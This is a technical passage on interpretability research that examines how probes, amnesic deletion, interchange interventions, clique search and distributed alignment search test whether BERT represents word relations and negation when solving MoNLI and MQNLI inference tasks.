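Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, gives the same definition of selectivity. The random labels must account for the shortcut that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B can recover the right answer from a given internal state of their step-by-step reasoning. The models recover it more often from earlier states than from later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising how early a state is. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position.

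### Probing BERT on MoNLI

Geiger and colleagues probed the BERT model they had fine-tuned on NMoNLI. They looked only at the vectors above three tokens, CLS and the swapped word in each sentence, which gives 36 positions across the twelve layers. At each position they trained one linear probe to predict the relation between the swapped words (the variable lexrel in INFER) and another to predict INFER's final answer. The probes first reduced each vector to four numbers.

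The relation and the answer are easy to tell apart in MoNLI because they agree only in the examples without "not", which make up 55 per cent of the dataset. A probe that could read only the relation would therefore do little better than chance on the answer. Since both tasks have two labels, even a useless control probe should score 50 per cent, which limits selectivity to about 50 points.

| Position | Relation between the words | Final answer |
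|---|---|---|
| Either swapped word, layers 1 to 12 | high accuracy and selectivity | high accuracy and selectivity |
| CLS, layers 1 and 2 | not both high | not both high |
| CLS, layers 3 and 4 | high accuracy and selectivity | moderate accuracy, low selectivity |
| CLS, layers 5 to 12 | high accuracy and selectivity | high accuracy and selectivity |

The third row suggested that BERT might solve the task in the same order as INFER. The relation between the words would reach the CLS vector by layer 3, and the network would then combine it with the negation, making the answer available from layer 5.

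But the probes could read the relation at 34 of the 36 positions, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might store it at any of them. The probes could also read the answer above both swapped words as early as layer 1. The CLS vector might therefore have received a finished answer from one of those positions, in which case layers 3 and 4 would not be a step in computing it.

It is also unclear whether the probes were reading a relation. Geiger and colleagues trained and evaluated them on all of MoNLI, so the same words occurred in training and evaluation. "Dog" is usually the more general word in its pair, so a probe above the hypothesis word could learn to label the second word as more general whenever it is "dog". The control task may not exclude this. If each sentence pair had its own random label, the control probe had to memorise up to 2,678 unrelated labels, while the real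 labels were the same for every sentence pair with the same two words. A stricter control would give each word one random label, as Hewitt and Liang did, but even that would not exclude the rival explanation that words are ranked by how general they are.

### Information with no effect on the output

Suppose that a probe does read exactly the right quantity. The network may still not use it, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues prove with a tiny network that adds three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*. It has three internal units and one output:

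*u*₁ = *i* + *j*

*u*₂ = *i* + *j* + *k*

*u*₃ = *k*

output = 0 × *u*₁ + 1 × *u*₂ + 0 × *u*₃

The network adds all three digits at once in *u*₂, and *u*₁ and *u*₃ have a weight of zero in the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. If we changed *u*₁ from 3 to 100, the output would still be 6. But a probe can read *i* + *j* from *u*₁ and *k* from *u*₃ without error, so probing would seem to confirm a researcher's mistaken guess that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third to the result.

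Selectivity doesn't help here, because the information is in *u*₁ and the simplest possible probe can read it. One could object that nobody would train a network with such idle units, and that training would put them to use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether trained NLI models also carry information they don't need.

They selected the roughly 70,000 MNLI training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a model choose between labels. They trained several networks on this set and, separately, on a random MNLI sample of the same size. Then they probed each network's sentence vectors for tense, using other sentences in which tense varied. They repeated the procedure for whether the subject is singular or plural, and again for the object. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent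 (guessing would score 50) for a BiLSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence.

| Property | Trained on ordinary MNLI | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The results of the two kinds of training differed by at most 2.7 points across all networks and properties. The probes also used different verbs and nouns in training and testing, so they could not have memorised which words are past or plural.

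Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the BiLSTM from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the model trained on the full MNLI set fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. That is still above chance, and holding tense constant again made almost no difference. A final experiment used strings of letters in place of sentences, and the label depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

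They did not test BERT, but it has even more opportunity to carry over information from pretraining, which sets nearly all of its initial weights. The relation between "plants" and "flowers" could be readable from BERT's vectors because that relation helped predict missing words, even if the fine-tuned model does not use it for NLI.

### What a failed probe shows

A successful probe therefore shows that a classifier of that kind can extract the information from a given position. Representational systematicity also depends on how the network uses the information, which a successful probe does not show.

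Ravichander and colleagues think a negative result can be more meaningful. If the information is not there, later layers can't be getting it from that position. However, a failed linear probe shows only that the information is not there in linear form. In MoNLI, for example, let *r* be 1 if the second word is more general and −1 if it is more specific, and let *n* be −1 under "not" and 1 otherwise. The right label is entailment when *r* × *n* = 1. If a vector contains *r* and *n*, a later layer could multiply them to get the answer. But a linear probe can label at most three of the four combinations correctly, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

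This might be why the probes predicted the answer with only moderate accuracy from the CLS position at layers 3 and 4. If so, the information needed for the answer was present there but not yet combined. The probes' failures at layers 1 and 2 narrow the search more, because they make it unlikely that the CLS vector contains the relation in an easily readable form before layer 3.

### Deleting what a probe can read

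To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers can delete that information and see whether the network's answers change. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the component the probe relied on from every vector, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing, then passed the altered vectors to the rest of the network.

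Deleting anything from a vector might do harm, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer, where the task was to predict words. All figures except the number of directions are percentages, and BERT's accuracy before any deletion was about 94 per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction after random deletion |
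|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role of a word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, but deleting this information did not harm performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much deletion harmed performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one.

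The first row is less impressive than it looks, because BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and random deletion was almost as harmful. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for the first three properties, and for two of them random deletion did more damage than INLP. They then tried two methods that delete only one direction for each type. One, LEACE, provably removes all the information that a linear probe could use. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that 20 rounds of INLP still left parts of speech readable at better than the guessing rate.

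With the newer methods, random deletion barely harmed BERT's word prediction and deleting a property harmed it more, so the prediction does seem to depend on all three properties. But the size of the effect varies greatly with the method. Deleting grammatical roles lowered performance by 85 points with INLP, 15 with the simpler of the new methods and 7 with LEACE.

A drop in accuracy can also come from deleting the wrong information. Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first recording whether "not" is present and the second whether the sentences contradict each other. A probe for "not" is trained on the vectors (1, 1), with "not", and (−1, −1), without it. The probe needs only the first number, but if training favours the widest possible gap between the two groups, it will give both numbers equal weight, because this increases each vector's distance from the boundary from 1 to √2. Deleting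 the direction the probe uses turns both vectors into (0, 0). A classifier that used only the second number could no longer tell the two vectors apart, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been relying on "not".

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe trained in this way will use the irrelevant feature even if the relevant one allows perfect accuracy, provided that the two are correlated in the examples nearest the boundary. This problem is realistic for NLI, where hypotheses with negation are often contradictions. In experiments on MNLI and other data, they found that INLP destroyed more of the information needed for the main task as this correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance.

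### Deleting the word relation from NLI models

The experiment closest to MoNLI, reported by Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, had the opposite problem. They used NLI pairs whose label depends on just two facts: how the swapped phrases are related and whether the context preserves or reverses the direction of entailment. Unlike MoNLI, their dataset includes unrelated phrases. Their main model, a large RoBERTa with extra training on this kind of inference, labelled 79.8 per cent of the pairs correctly. They applied INLP to its final CLS vector.

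| Information deleted | Probe accuracy before (%) | Probe accuracy after (%) | Change in NLI accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | +0.1 |
| Direction of the context | 87.7 | 41.4 | −0.1 |
| Both | 64.5 | 20.5 | +0.3 |
| The right label itself | 78.1 | 40.6 | −1.6 |

The last row shows that we can't use the reasoning of amnesic probing to conclude from the first three rows that the model uses neither fact. The model computes its label from this one vector, so its output must depend on whether the vector contains the label. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vector contains the same information many times over and that INLP deleted too little of it. Deleting random directions had no effect either, so the usual comparison was uninformative.

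There may be a further reason. They assume that the part of the model after the CLS vector is linear, and so can't use anything a linear probe would miss. If that were so, a well-trained linear probe should do about as well as the model, but after the deletion the probe scored 41 per cent and the model 78. RoBERTa's standard output stage in fact includes a non-linear layer, which might recover information that INLP had only hidden from linear probes.

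Rozanova and colleagues also tried the reverse operation, mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else. NLI accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the relation between the phrases, but directions for the context's monotonicity raised it not much faster than random directions did. This fits the idea that the model uses the relation, but it isn't strong evidence, because three random directions could sometimes match the full model's accuracy.

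Deletion may be the wrong kind of change. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared ways of altering what BERT's vectors encode about whether a subject is singular or plural. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how fully it changed that property and how little it disturbed the number of a nearby noun. In the final layer, the deletion method INLP scored 0.33 and 0.78. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the vector towards the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that this is because a subject in English is always either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to a vector with the number deleted. Changing "boy" to "boys", by contrast, gives an ordinary sentence, and the network's vectors for that sentence show what the altered state should look like.

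## What does swapping internal states add?

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces an internal vector from one run with the vector from the same place in the other, and lets the remaining layers compute a label. Geiger and colleagues developed the method for their MoNLI study. The swap deletes nothing, and the new vector is one the network actually produces for some pair of sentences.

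If the label changes after a swap, the vector affects the output, but we still don't know what it represents. To find out, we need a hypothesis that predicts which swaps should change the label and which shouldn't. In the MoNLI study, that hypothesis is the algorithm INFER.

### INFER and the equation it has to satisfy

INFER takes a MoNLI example *i* and has four lines:

1. Set lexrel to the relation between the two words that differ.
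2. If *i* contains "not",
3. return the reverse of lexrel.
4. Otherwise, return lexrel.

The variable lexrel is ⊏ if the premise word is more specific than the hypothesis word, as in "pug" and "dog", and ⊐ if it is more general, as in "tree" and "elm". The output has the same two values, with ⊏ standing for entailment and ⊐ for neutral. The first line assumes knowledge of word meanings, so INFER is a hypothesis about how a model uses the relation between the words, not about how the model finds that relation.

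Suppose that INFER is processing example *i*, and just after the first line we replace lexrel with the value it has for another example, *j*. Write INFER(*i* ← *j*) for the result. If the two values are the same, nothing changes. If they differ, the output is reversed:

INFER(*i* ← *j*) = INFER(*i*) if lexrel(*i*) = lexrel(*j*), and the reverse of INFER(*i*) otherwise

Now let *L* be a position in BERT, such as layer 3 above the hypothesis word, and write BERT*ᴸ*(*i* ← *j*) for the label BERT gives to *i* when the vector at *L* comes from *j*. If BERT stores lexrel at *L* and uses it as INFER does, then for every *i* and *j*:

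BERT*ᴸ*(*i* ← *j*) = INFER(*i* ← *j*)

If *i* and *j* are the same example, the swap has no effect, and the equation holds exactly when BERT labels the example correctly. An ordinary accuracy test checks only these cases.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with pugs and elms.

| | Premise | Hypothesis | lexrel | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A pug runs | A dog runs | ⊏ | entailment |
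| Target | This is not a tree | This is not an elm | ⊐ | entailment |
| Target after the swap | This is not a tree | This is not an elm | ⊏ (from the source) | neutral (predicted) |

The source is an entailment because pugs are dogs. In the target, "tree" is more general than "elm", and "not" reverses this, so the target is an entailment too. If the vector above "dog" stores ⊏ and we put it in place of the vector above "elm", BERT should reverse ⊏ to ⊐ and answer "neutral". Neither example had that label before the swap, so BERT can't have copied a "neutral" answer from the source. If the label remains "entailment", BERT must be getting the relation from somewhere else or not using it.

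### The search for cliques

Testing every ordered pair of MoNLI examples at one position takes 2,678² swaps, about 7 million. Testing all 36 positions that Geiger and colleagues had probed would take about 258 million, more than they could run. So they ran randomly chosen swaps at each position, picked the position with the most promising results, which was the layer 3 vector above the hypothesis word, and ran all 7 million swaps only there.

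They didn't expect the equation to hold for all of MoNLI, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gives the predicted label. They built a graph with a node for each example and an edge between two examples if the swaps in both directions give the predicted label. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two share an edge. If BERT used INFER throughout MoNLI and kept lexrel at this position, the whole graph would be one clique of 2,678 nodes.

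A large clique can also occur at a position that has no effect on the output. A swap there never changes the label, which is what INFER predicts for any two examples with the same lexrel. Every MoNLI pair occurs in both orders, so half of the examples have each value. A network that labelled all of MoNLI correctly would therefore produce two cliques of 1,339 examples at any such position. To exclude these cases, Geiger and colleagues accepted a clique only if some of its swaps changed the label. INFER predicts a change only between examples with different values of lexrel, so an accepted clique has to contain both values.

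Nobody knows an efficient way to find the largest clique in every graph, so they used an approximate method. An edge is causal if its swaps change the label. The method repeatedly removes the example with the fewest causal edges until every remaining example has at least a set minimum. It then repeatedly removes the example with the fewest edges of any kind until the rest form a clique. They tried minimums from 1 to 10 and kept the best results.

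The procedure found four cliques that shared no examples, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Together they cover 245 of the 2,678 examples, or 9 per cent. In the largest, all 98 × 97 = 9,506 swaps between different examples gave the label that INFER predicts. If the clique were evenly divided between the two values of lexrel, 4,802 of those swaps would have changed the label and 4,704 would have left it unchanged.

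Swapping internal states provides evidence that no accuracy score does. A model that stored a label for each pair of words under "not" could get all 98 examples right, but it would have no separate state for the relation. We would then have no reason to expect a vector from a sentence about dogs to have a predictable effect in a sentence about trees. Inside the clique, the rest of the network responds to vectors from different examples as if only the relation mattered, which is close to what representational systematicity requires.

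### Nine per cent and ninety per cent

The same BERT model labelled 90 per cent of the held-out NMoNLI examples correctly. Accuracy is measured one example at a time, while an example belongs to a clique only if it matches every other member. The two percentages therefore don't show that the model uses INFER for one example in ten and some shortcut for most of the others.

A modest number of failed swaps can break a graph into small cliques. If ten examples form five couples, and swaps work between any two examples except partners, then 40 of the 45 possible pairs have an edge. But the largest clique has only five members, because it can include only one example from each couple. The 9 per cent is the share of MoNLI covered by the cliques that the search found, so the share of swaps with the predicted result could be much higher.

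The cliques are also unrepresentative of the dataset. Geiger and colleagues list 69 distinct words in MoNLI as hyponyms. The largest clique involves only 13 of them, whereas random samples of 98 examples consistently included more than 30. In the published paper, they take this as a sign that the clique reflects "a coherent semantic space". In the earlier version, they wrote more cautiously that it was hard to say what the pattern reveals about how BERT forms its representations.

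The narrow range of words makes the result less general. If many members of a clique share a hypothesis word, say "dog", many of the swaps replace one vector for "dog" with another. These swaps should have little effect whether or not the vector stores a relation. The most informative swaps are between examples with unrelated words, such as "pug" and "elm".

### Could the cliques be due to chance?

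To judge whether such cliques might arise by luck, Geiger and colleagues compared them with a random graph. It has the same number of nodes, *n* = 2,678, and a coin flip decides whether any two of them have an edge. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* nodes, and each choice contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs that all need an edge, so the expected number of cliques of size *k* is:

C(*n*, *k*) × 2^(−*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

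(The minus sign is missing from the formula as printed in the paper.)

| Size of clique | Expected number in the random graph |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.65 |
| 19 | 0.0003 |
| 21 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 37 | 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
| 98 | 10⁻¹²⁵⁰ |

Even the smallest of the four cliques is far larger than coin flips would produce. The coin-flip comparison also overstates how many edges would arise by chance, because an edge requires the predicted label in both directions. If each swap gave a random label, only a quarter of the pairs would have an edge, not half.

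But a failed swap is unlikely to produce random labels. Replacing one of the 17 or so vectors in a layer may often do nothing, in which case all the examples with the same value of lexrel match each other. Suppose this is true of a position, except that 7 per cent of the pairs with different values of lexrel also match. An example would then have about 94 matching partners with the opposite value. Those partners share a value, so they all match one another and form a clique of about 95 with the example. This clique would contain 94 causal edges and be nearly as large as the largest in the study, even though swaps at this position usually have no effect.

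Such a clique would be very lopsided, with 94 examples having one value of lexrel and only one having the other. The balance between the two values therefore matters as much as the clique's size. Geiger and colleagues report that each of their four cliques has many pairs whose swaps changed the label, which is reassuring, but the lopsided clique could also have many such pairs.

Chance cliques also become larger when matches are common. If each pair independently had a 92 per cent chance of matching, we would expect to find cliques of 98 by chance. That wouldn't count against INFER, because a 92 per cent match rate would itself be impressive if it held both for pairs with the same value of lexrel and for pairs with different values. But it means that match rates, reported separately for the two kinds of pair, would be easier to interpret than the size of the largest clique.

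Later work adopted a similar measure. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post that reviews the research on MoNLI and later work, defines interchange intervention accuracy as the network's accuracy under swaps, where the algorithm's outputs count as the correct answers. It also reports that a network can be perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs but not under swaps.

### What else could the vector contain?

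A swap might give the predicted label for an unintended reason. The table lists five possible contributions of the vector above the hypothesis word and when a swap would agree with INFER in each case. This analysis is not in the MoNLI paper, but follows from the definitions, assuming BERT labels the original examples correctly.

| What the network takes from the vector | When a swap agrees with INFER |
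|---|---|
| The relation between the two words | Always |
| Which of the two words is more general | Always |
| The final answer | When both examples contain "not" or neither does |
| The hypothesis word itself | When the new combination of words happens to have the predicted label |
| Nothing | When both examples have the same lexrel |

The second row describes the rival that ranks words by generality. Neither accuracy scores nor swaps within MoNLI can distinguish it from INFER, so a researcher would need to swap in vectors from mismatched pairs such as "pug" and "furniture".

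The third row is a problem for any clique that consists only of negated examples. If the vector contains the final answer, a swap between two negated examples gives the target the source's label, which is the reverse of the source's lexrel. INFER predicts the same label. Swapping the final answer could thus produce a large clique with many label changes but no evidence of an intermediate variable. Only swaps between a negated and an unnegated example, like the one with pugs and elms, can distinguish the final answer from an intermediate variable. Geiger and colleagues list the word pairs in the largest clique but do not report how many contain "not".

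The final CLS vector is an extreme case because BERT computes the label from it alone. A swap there must therefore give the target the source's label, so the negated examples that BERT labels correctly should form a clique at that position, probably with more than a thousand members. It is unclear why this position did not look more promising than layer 3 when the researchers sampled swaps at all 36 positions. If they had chosen it, the clique would have been much larger but would have provided almost no information about INFER.

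The hypothesis word itself (fourth row) can explain even the swap used to illustrate the method. If the vector above "dog" contained only that word, the network would be comparing "This is not a tree" with "This is not a dog" after the swap. The correct label for that pair is "neutral", which INFER also predicts. A better test would take its source vector from "A dog runs" and "A pug runs", where lexrel is ⊐. INFER predicts that the target remains an entailment, but "This is not a tree" doesn't entail "This is not a pug".

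The four cliques probably include many of these more informative swaps, because all their members have to match in both directions and the largest contains 13 different words. The cliques make it unlikely that the vector contains only a word's identity. The strength of their evidence for lexrel over the final answer depends on the mixture of negated and unnegated examples, and they provide no evidence for lexrel over a comparison of generality.

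### Layers 3 and 11

In the earlier version of their paper, Geiger and colleagues also compared swaps with probes. After testing layer 3, they ran all 7 million swaps at one more position above the hypothesis word, in layer 11. The probes in the table predicted lexrel.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 99% | 100% |
| Control probe accuracy | 72% | 71% |
| Largest cliques | 98, 63, 47 and 37 | none |

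Layer 11 has slightly higher selectivity than layer 3 (29 points against 27), so the probe results alone give no reason to prefer layer 3. But at layer 11, Geiger and colleagues found no set of examples on which swapping internal states had the effect that INFER predicts.

They chose these two layers because the sampled swaps showed the most clustering at one and very little at the other, so we can't infer from the contrast how often probes and swaps disagree. But layer 11 is a more realistic comparison for layer 3 than a random graph is. It is in the same network, and the same search on the same examples found nothing there.

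Probing and swapping disagree in a similar way in the last layer because of BERT's design. Only that layer's CLS vector contributes to the label, so swapping the vectors above the two words can't have any effect. Yet the probes predicted lexrel from those vectors with high accuracy and selectivity. One layer earlier, the vector above the hypothesis word can still influence the output, but only through the last layer's computation of the CLS vector. If the CLS vector already contains the answer by then, the hypothesis word's vector has little left to contribute. This would explain the result at layer 11, although the swaps don't show when BERT reaches its answer.

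### Causal abstraction

In the published paper, Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that their method was "not yet formally grounded". Geiger, Lu and colleagues grounded it in their 2021 paper on MQNLI by adapting the theory of causal abstraction, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern had developed to compare a detailed causal model with a simpler one. Here the network is the detailed model and the algorithm is the simpler one. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same result as making the corresponding changes in the network.

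An alignment specifies which changes to the network correspond to which changes to the algorithm. In the more general theory Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues later published, an alignment gives each variable of the algorithm its own set of variables in the network, along with a function that translates their values. For lexrel, the set could be the 768 numbers in the layer 3 vector above the hypothesis word, and the function would sort these vectors into ⊏ and ⊐. An interchange intervention doesn't require writing this function down, because the run on example *j* supplies a vector and the algorithm determines which value that vector should represent.

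The tiny addition network from the discussion of probes is a good example. It computes *u*₁ = *i* + *j*, *u*₂ = *i* + *j* + *k* and *u*₃ = *k*, and outputs *u*₂. The hypothesis is again that it computes an intermediate sum of the first two numbers. Stanford AI Lab works through this hypothesis with the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6). For the first input, the intermediate sum is 4 and the output is 9. For the second, they are 9 and 15. If we process the first input but take the intermediate sum from the second, the hypothesised algorithm returns 9 + 5 = 14.

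| Unit swapped | Output of the network | Output of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| *u*₁ | 9 | 14 |
| *u*₂ | 15 | 14 |
| *u*₃ | 9 | 14 |

No unit plays the role of the intermediate sum. Swapping several units at once doesn't help either, because the output is always 9 or 15. If we change the weights so that the output is *u*₁ + *u*₃, the network still adds every set of three numbers correctly, and a probe would give the same results as before, since the units have the same values. But swapping *u*₁ now gives 14, so only an intervention reveals that the two networks work differently.

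### Swaps on MQNLI

INFER has one intermediate variable, while the composition tree for MQNLI has one for each pair of phrases it compares. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested the tree one pair at a time. For each of 13 pairs of words or phrases, they wrote a simplified algorithm that computes the relation between the two, stores it in a single variable, and then works out the label from that variable and the rest of the sentence.

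For example, take the premise "Some happy baker runs" and the hypothesis "No baker runs" (a simplified pair, since MQNLI sentences also have objects). "Happy baker" is more specific than "baker", so the relation between the noun phrases is entailment, and the sentences contradict each other. If we replace that relation with reverse entailment, the algorithm should return neutral, the label for "Some baker runs" and "No happy baker runs". To test the network in the same way, we replace the vector at the chosen position with the one from another example whose noun phrases stand in reverse entailment, and check whether the label changes from contradiction to neutral.

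The researchers fine-tuned BERT and trained a BiLSTM on the hardest fair split, then sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly. This gave a million ordered pairs for each position. For each variable, they tried dozens of positions in BERT, above the relevant words, CLS and the separators. As with MoNLI, they looked for the largest clique containing at least one swap that should change the label and does. The table gives the best result for each variable, as a number of examples out of 1,000.

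| Relation stored in the variable | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Between the object noun phrases | 383 | 7 |
| Between the negations | 214 | 7 |
| Between the object adjectives | 141 | 9 |
| Between the subject quantifiers | 131 | 7 |
| Between the negated predicates | 118 | 9 |
| Between the verbs with their adverbs | 114 | 4 |
| Between the verbs | 114 | 4 |
| Between the object nouns | 88 | 7 |
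| Between the adverbs | 79 | 14 |
| Between the object quantifiers | 73 | 9 |
| Between the subject noun phrases | 67 | 10 |
| Between the subject adjectives | 67 | 25 |
| Between the subject nouns | 55 | 12 |

The BiLSTM had labelled 99.4 per cent of its training examples correctly but had done much worse than BERT on the test set. If a coin flip decided each edge in a graph of 1,000 examples, the largest clique would usually contain 15 examples. The BiLSTM's largest clique exceeded that size for only one variable, so the search doesn't find large cliques in every network that has learned its training data.

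BERT's best result came from swapping the layer 4 vector above the adjective in the premise's object. For 383 of the 1,000 examples, this had the same effect as swapping the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "rock" and "large rock". That relation depends on four words, the adjective and noun in each sentence, so by layer 4 the network had apparently combined information from all four into one vector, which BERT's design does not require.

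Geiger, Lu and colleagues checked whether a slightly different variable would fit better by removing one or two of the four words from the calculation, or adding one from elsewhere in the sentence. None of the alternatives gave a larger clique, and some gave much smaller ones, down to 88 examples when they left out both adjectives. But adding the premise's subject noun gave 372 examples, close to the original 383, and adding the premise's verb gave 356. The swaps are therefore stronger evidence that the vector depends on both noun phrases than that it depends on nothing else.

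They also probed BERT for the relation between the object noun phrases. The probes could read it at nearly all the positions tested, and accounting for selectivity didn't change the overall result. But swaps that should have changed the label succeeded at only a few positions. They compared swapping with integrated gradients too, a method that estimates how much each vector contributes to the output for a given input. Integrated gradients can detect a vector's influence but can't identify what information it carries, whereas a successful set of swaps is evidence about both.

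### What "partially realises" means

Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that BERT "partially realizes" the causal structure of the tree. Two reasons for the qualification are that each result holds only for a subset of examples and that they tested each variable separately. The 383 examples for the object noun phrases and the 214 for the negations come from different graphs and may not overlap much. In the tree, the relation between the object noun phrases feeds into the relation between larger phrases, which feeds into the label. Swapping one variable at a time doesn't test whether BERT passes information along in this order.

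The share of a graph that its largest clique covers usually depends on the number of nodes. In a random graph, for instance, the largest clique grows much more slowly than the graph, so its share shrinks as the sample grows. We therefore can't infer from a clique of 383 out of 1,000 MQNLI examples that BERT uses the relation between object noun phrases in 38 per cent of all MQNLI examples. We also can't infer that BERT is several times more systematic on MQNLI than on MoNLI, where the largest clique covers 98 out of 2,678 examples.

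The size of a clique also depends on how often the variable affects the label. If the nouns in the two sentences are unrelated, for example, many changes elsewhere leave the label neutral, and swaps that should have no effect can succeed even if the network doesn't use the variable. Geiger, Lu and colleagues required only one label-changing swap in each clique. They argued that this guarantees that the network uses the variable, but a clique with one such swap is much weaker evidence than a clique with thousands. They also reported separate success rates for label-changing swaps, which help because they exclude swaps that should leave the label unchanged.

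### Structure that the search could miss

A small verified subset also doesn't show that BERT does something else on the remaining examples. Geiger and colleagues give several reasons for this in the MoNLI study. They ran the full set of swaps for the published result at only one position. They also assumed that BERT stores lexrel in the same place for every input, but it might use different positions for different sentences. Each position would then yield only a partial clique, even if the network computed the relation every time.

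A whole vector may also be the wrong unit to swap. BERT could store the relation in a few of the 768 numbers and use the others for something unrelated, such as the word's grammatical role. Swapping all of them could then change the label even if the relation was where the researchers thought. BERT could also spread the relation over several vectors, so that replacing one would leave conflicting copies of the old value in the others. Finally, the greedy search may not find the largest clique, even for the position it examines.

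Researchers can't test every possible set of vectors. The sentence pair about plants and flowers has 204 vectors, which gives 2²⁰⁴, or about 10⁶¹, sets of whole vectors, not counting parts of vectors or different choices for different inputs. In practice, as Stanford AI Lab describes, researchers use probes to find likely positions and then test those with swaps. This saves time, but the result at layer 11 shows that a probe can identify the wrong position.

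A negative result therefore applies only to the alignments tested so far. The swaps at layer 11 are evidence that BERT doesn't use that one vector the way INFER uses lexrel, but BERT could still be using INFER and have used the relation in an earlier layer. A positive result doesn't depend on the untested positions, since the 9,506 successful swaps in the largest clique would remain successful whatever a further search found.

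Researchers who can train the network can choose the position in advance instead of searching for it. In interchange intervention training, they perform swaps during training, use the algorithm to label the results, and adjust the weights so that the network gives those labels. In the addition example, the network would learn both to add (1, 3, 5) correctly and to return 14 when the chosen unit's value comes from the run on (4, 5, 6). This method can produce a network with a known internal structure, but researchers can't use it to find out which structure BERT acquired from ordinary fine-tuning on MoNLI.

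## How far can structural evidence be trusted?

The clique search on MoNLI swapped whole vectors, so it could have missed a relation that BERT stores in part of a vector or mixes with other information. Researchers have since found ways to learn where in a vector a variable lies, and to train a network to store it in a place they choose. These methods give much closer matches between networks and algorithms than the cliques did. But it is hard to tell how much of a match comes from the network and how much from the method that found it.

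### Learning which part to swap

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). They explain the idea with a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*". It receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and answers "true" if its output is above zero:

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

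*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.8

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose we align *h*₁ with *p* and *h*₂ with *q*, run the network on (0, 1), and replace *h*₁ with its value from the run on (1, 1). The algorithm now has two true values and returns "true", but the network's output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The alignment is wrong, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ are *p* and *q* rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, replace the first number with its value from the run on (1, 1), and rotate again, the output is 0.08, which means "true". The network's outputs also match the algorithm's for all the other swaps made this way.

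For BERT, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns a matrix *R* that rotates the 768-number vector at a chosen position:

1. Run the network on a target and a source example, and multiply each one's vector by *R*.
2. Replace the first *k* numbers of the target's rotated vector with those of the source's.
3. Multiply the result by *R*⁻¹, put it back into the network, and compute the label.
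4. Compare this label with the one the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap, and adjust *R* to reduce the difference.

The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers choose *k* by hand in the original method, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns it.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network outputs the same label as the algorithm. Unlike clique size, IIA counts every swap, so a few failures lower it only slightly. But its chance level depends on the task. On MoNLI, when swaps have no effect on the network's label, it still matches INFER's half the time, so an IIA of 50 per cent is no evidence of structure.

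### A relation or a pair of words?

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model they had fine-tuned on MoNLI until it made no errors on training or test examples. They looked only at the CLS vector, in three layers, and compared three algorithms. The first has separate variables for lexrel and the presence of "not", the second has only lexrel, and the third stores only the identity of the premise word and leaves the rest of the computation until later. The table gives IIA in per cent for the largest subspaces they tried.

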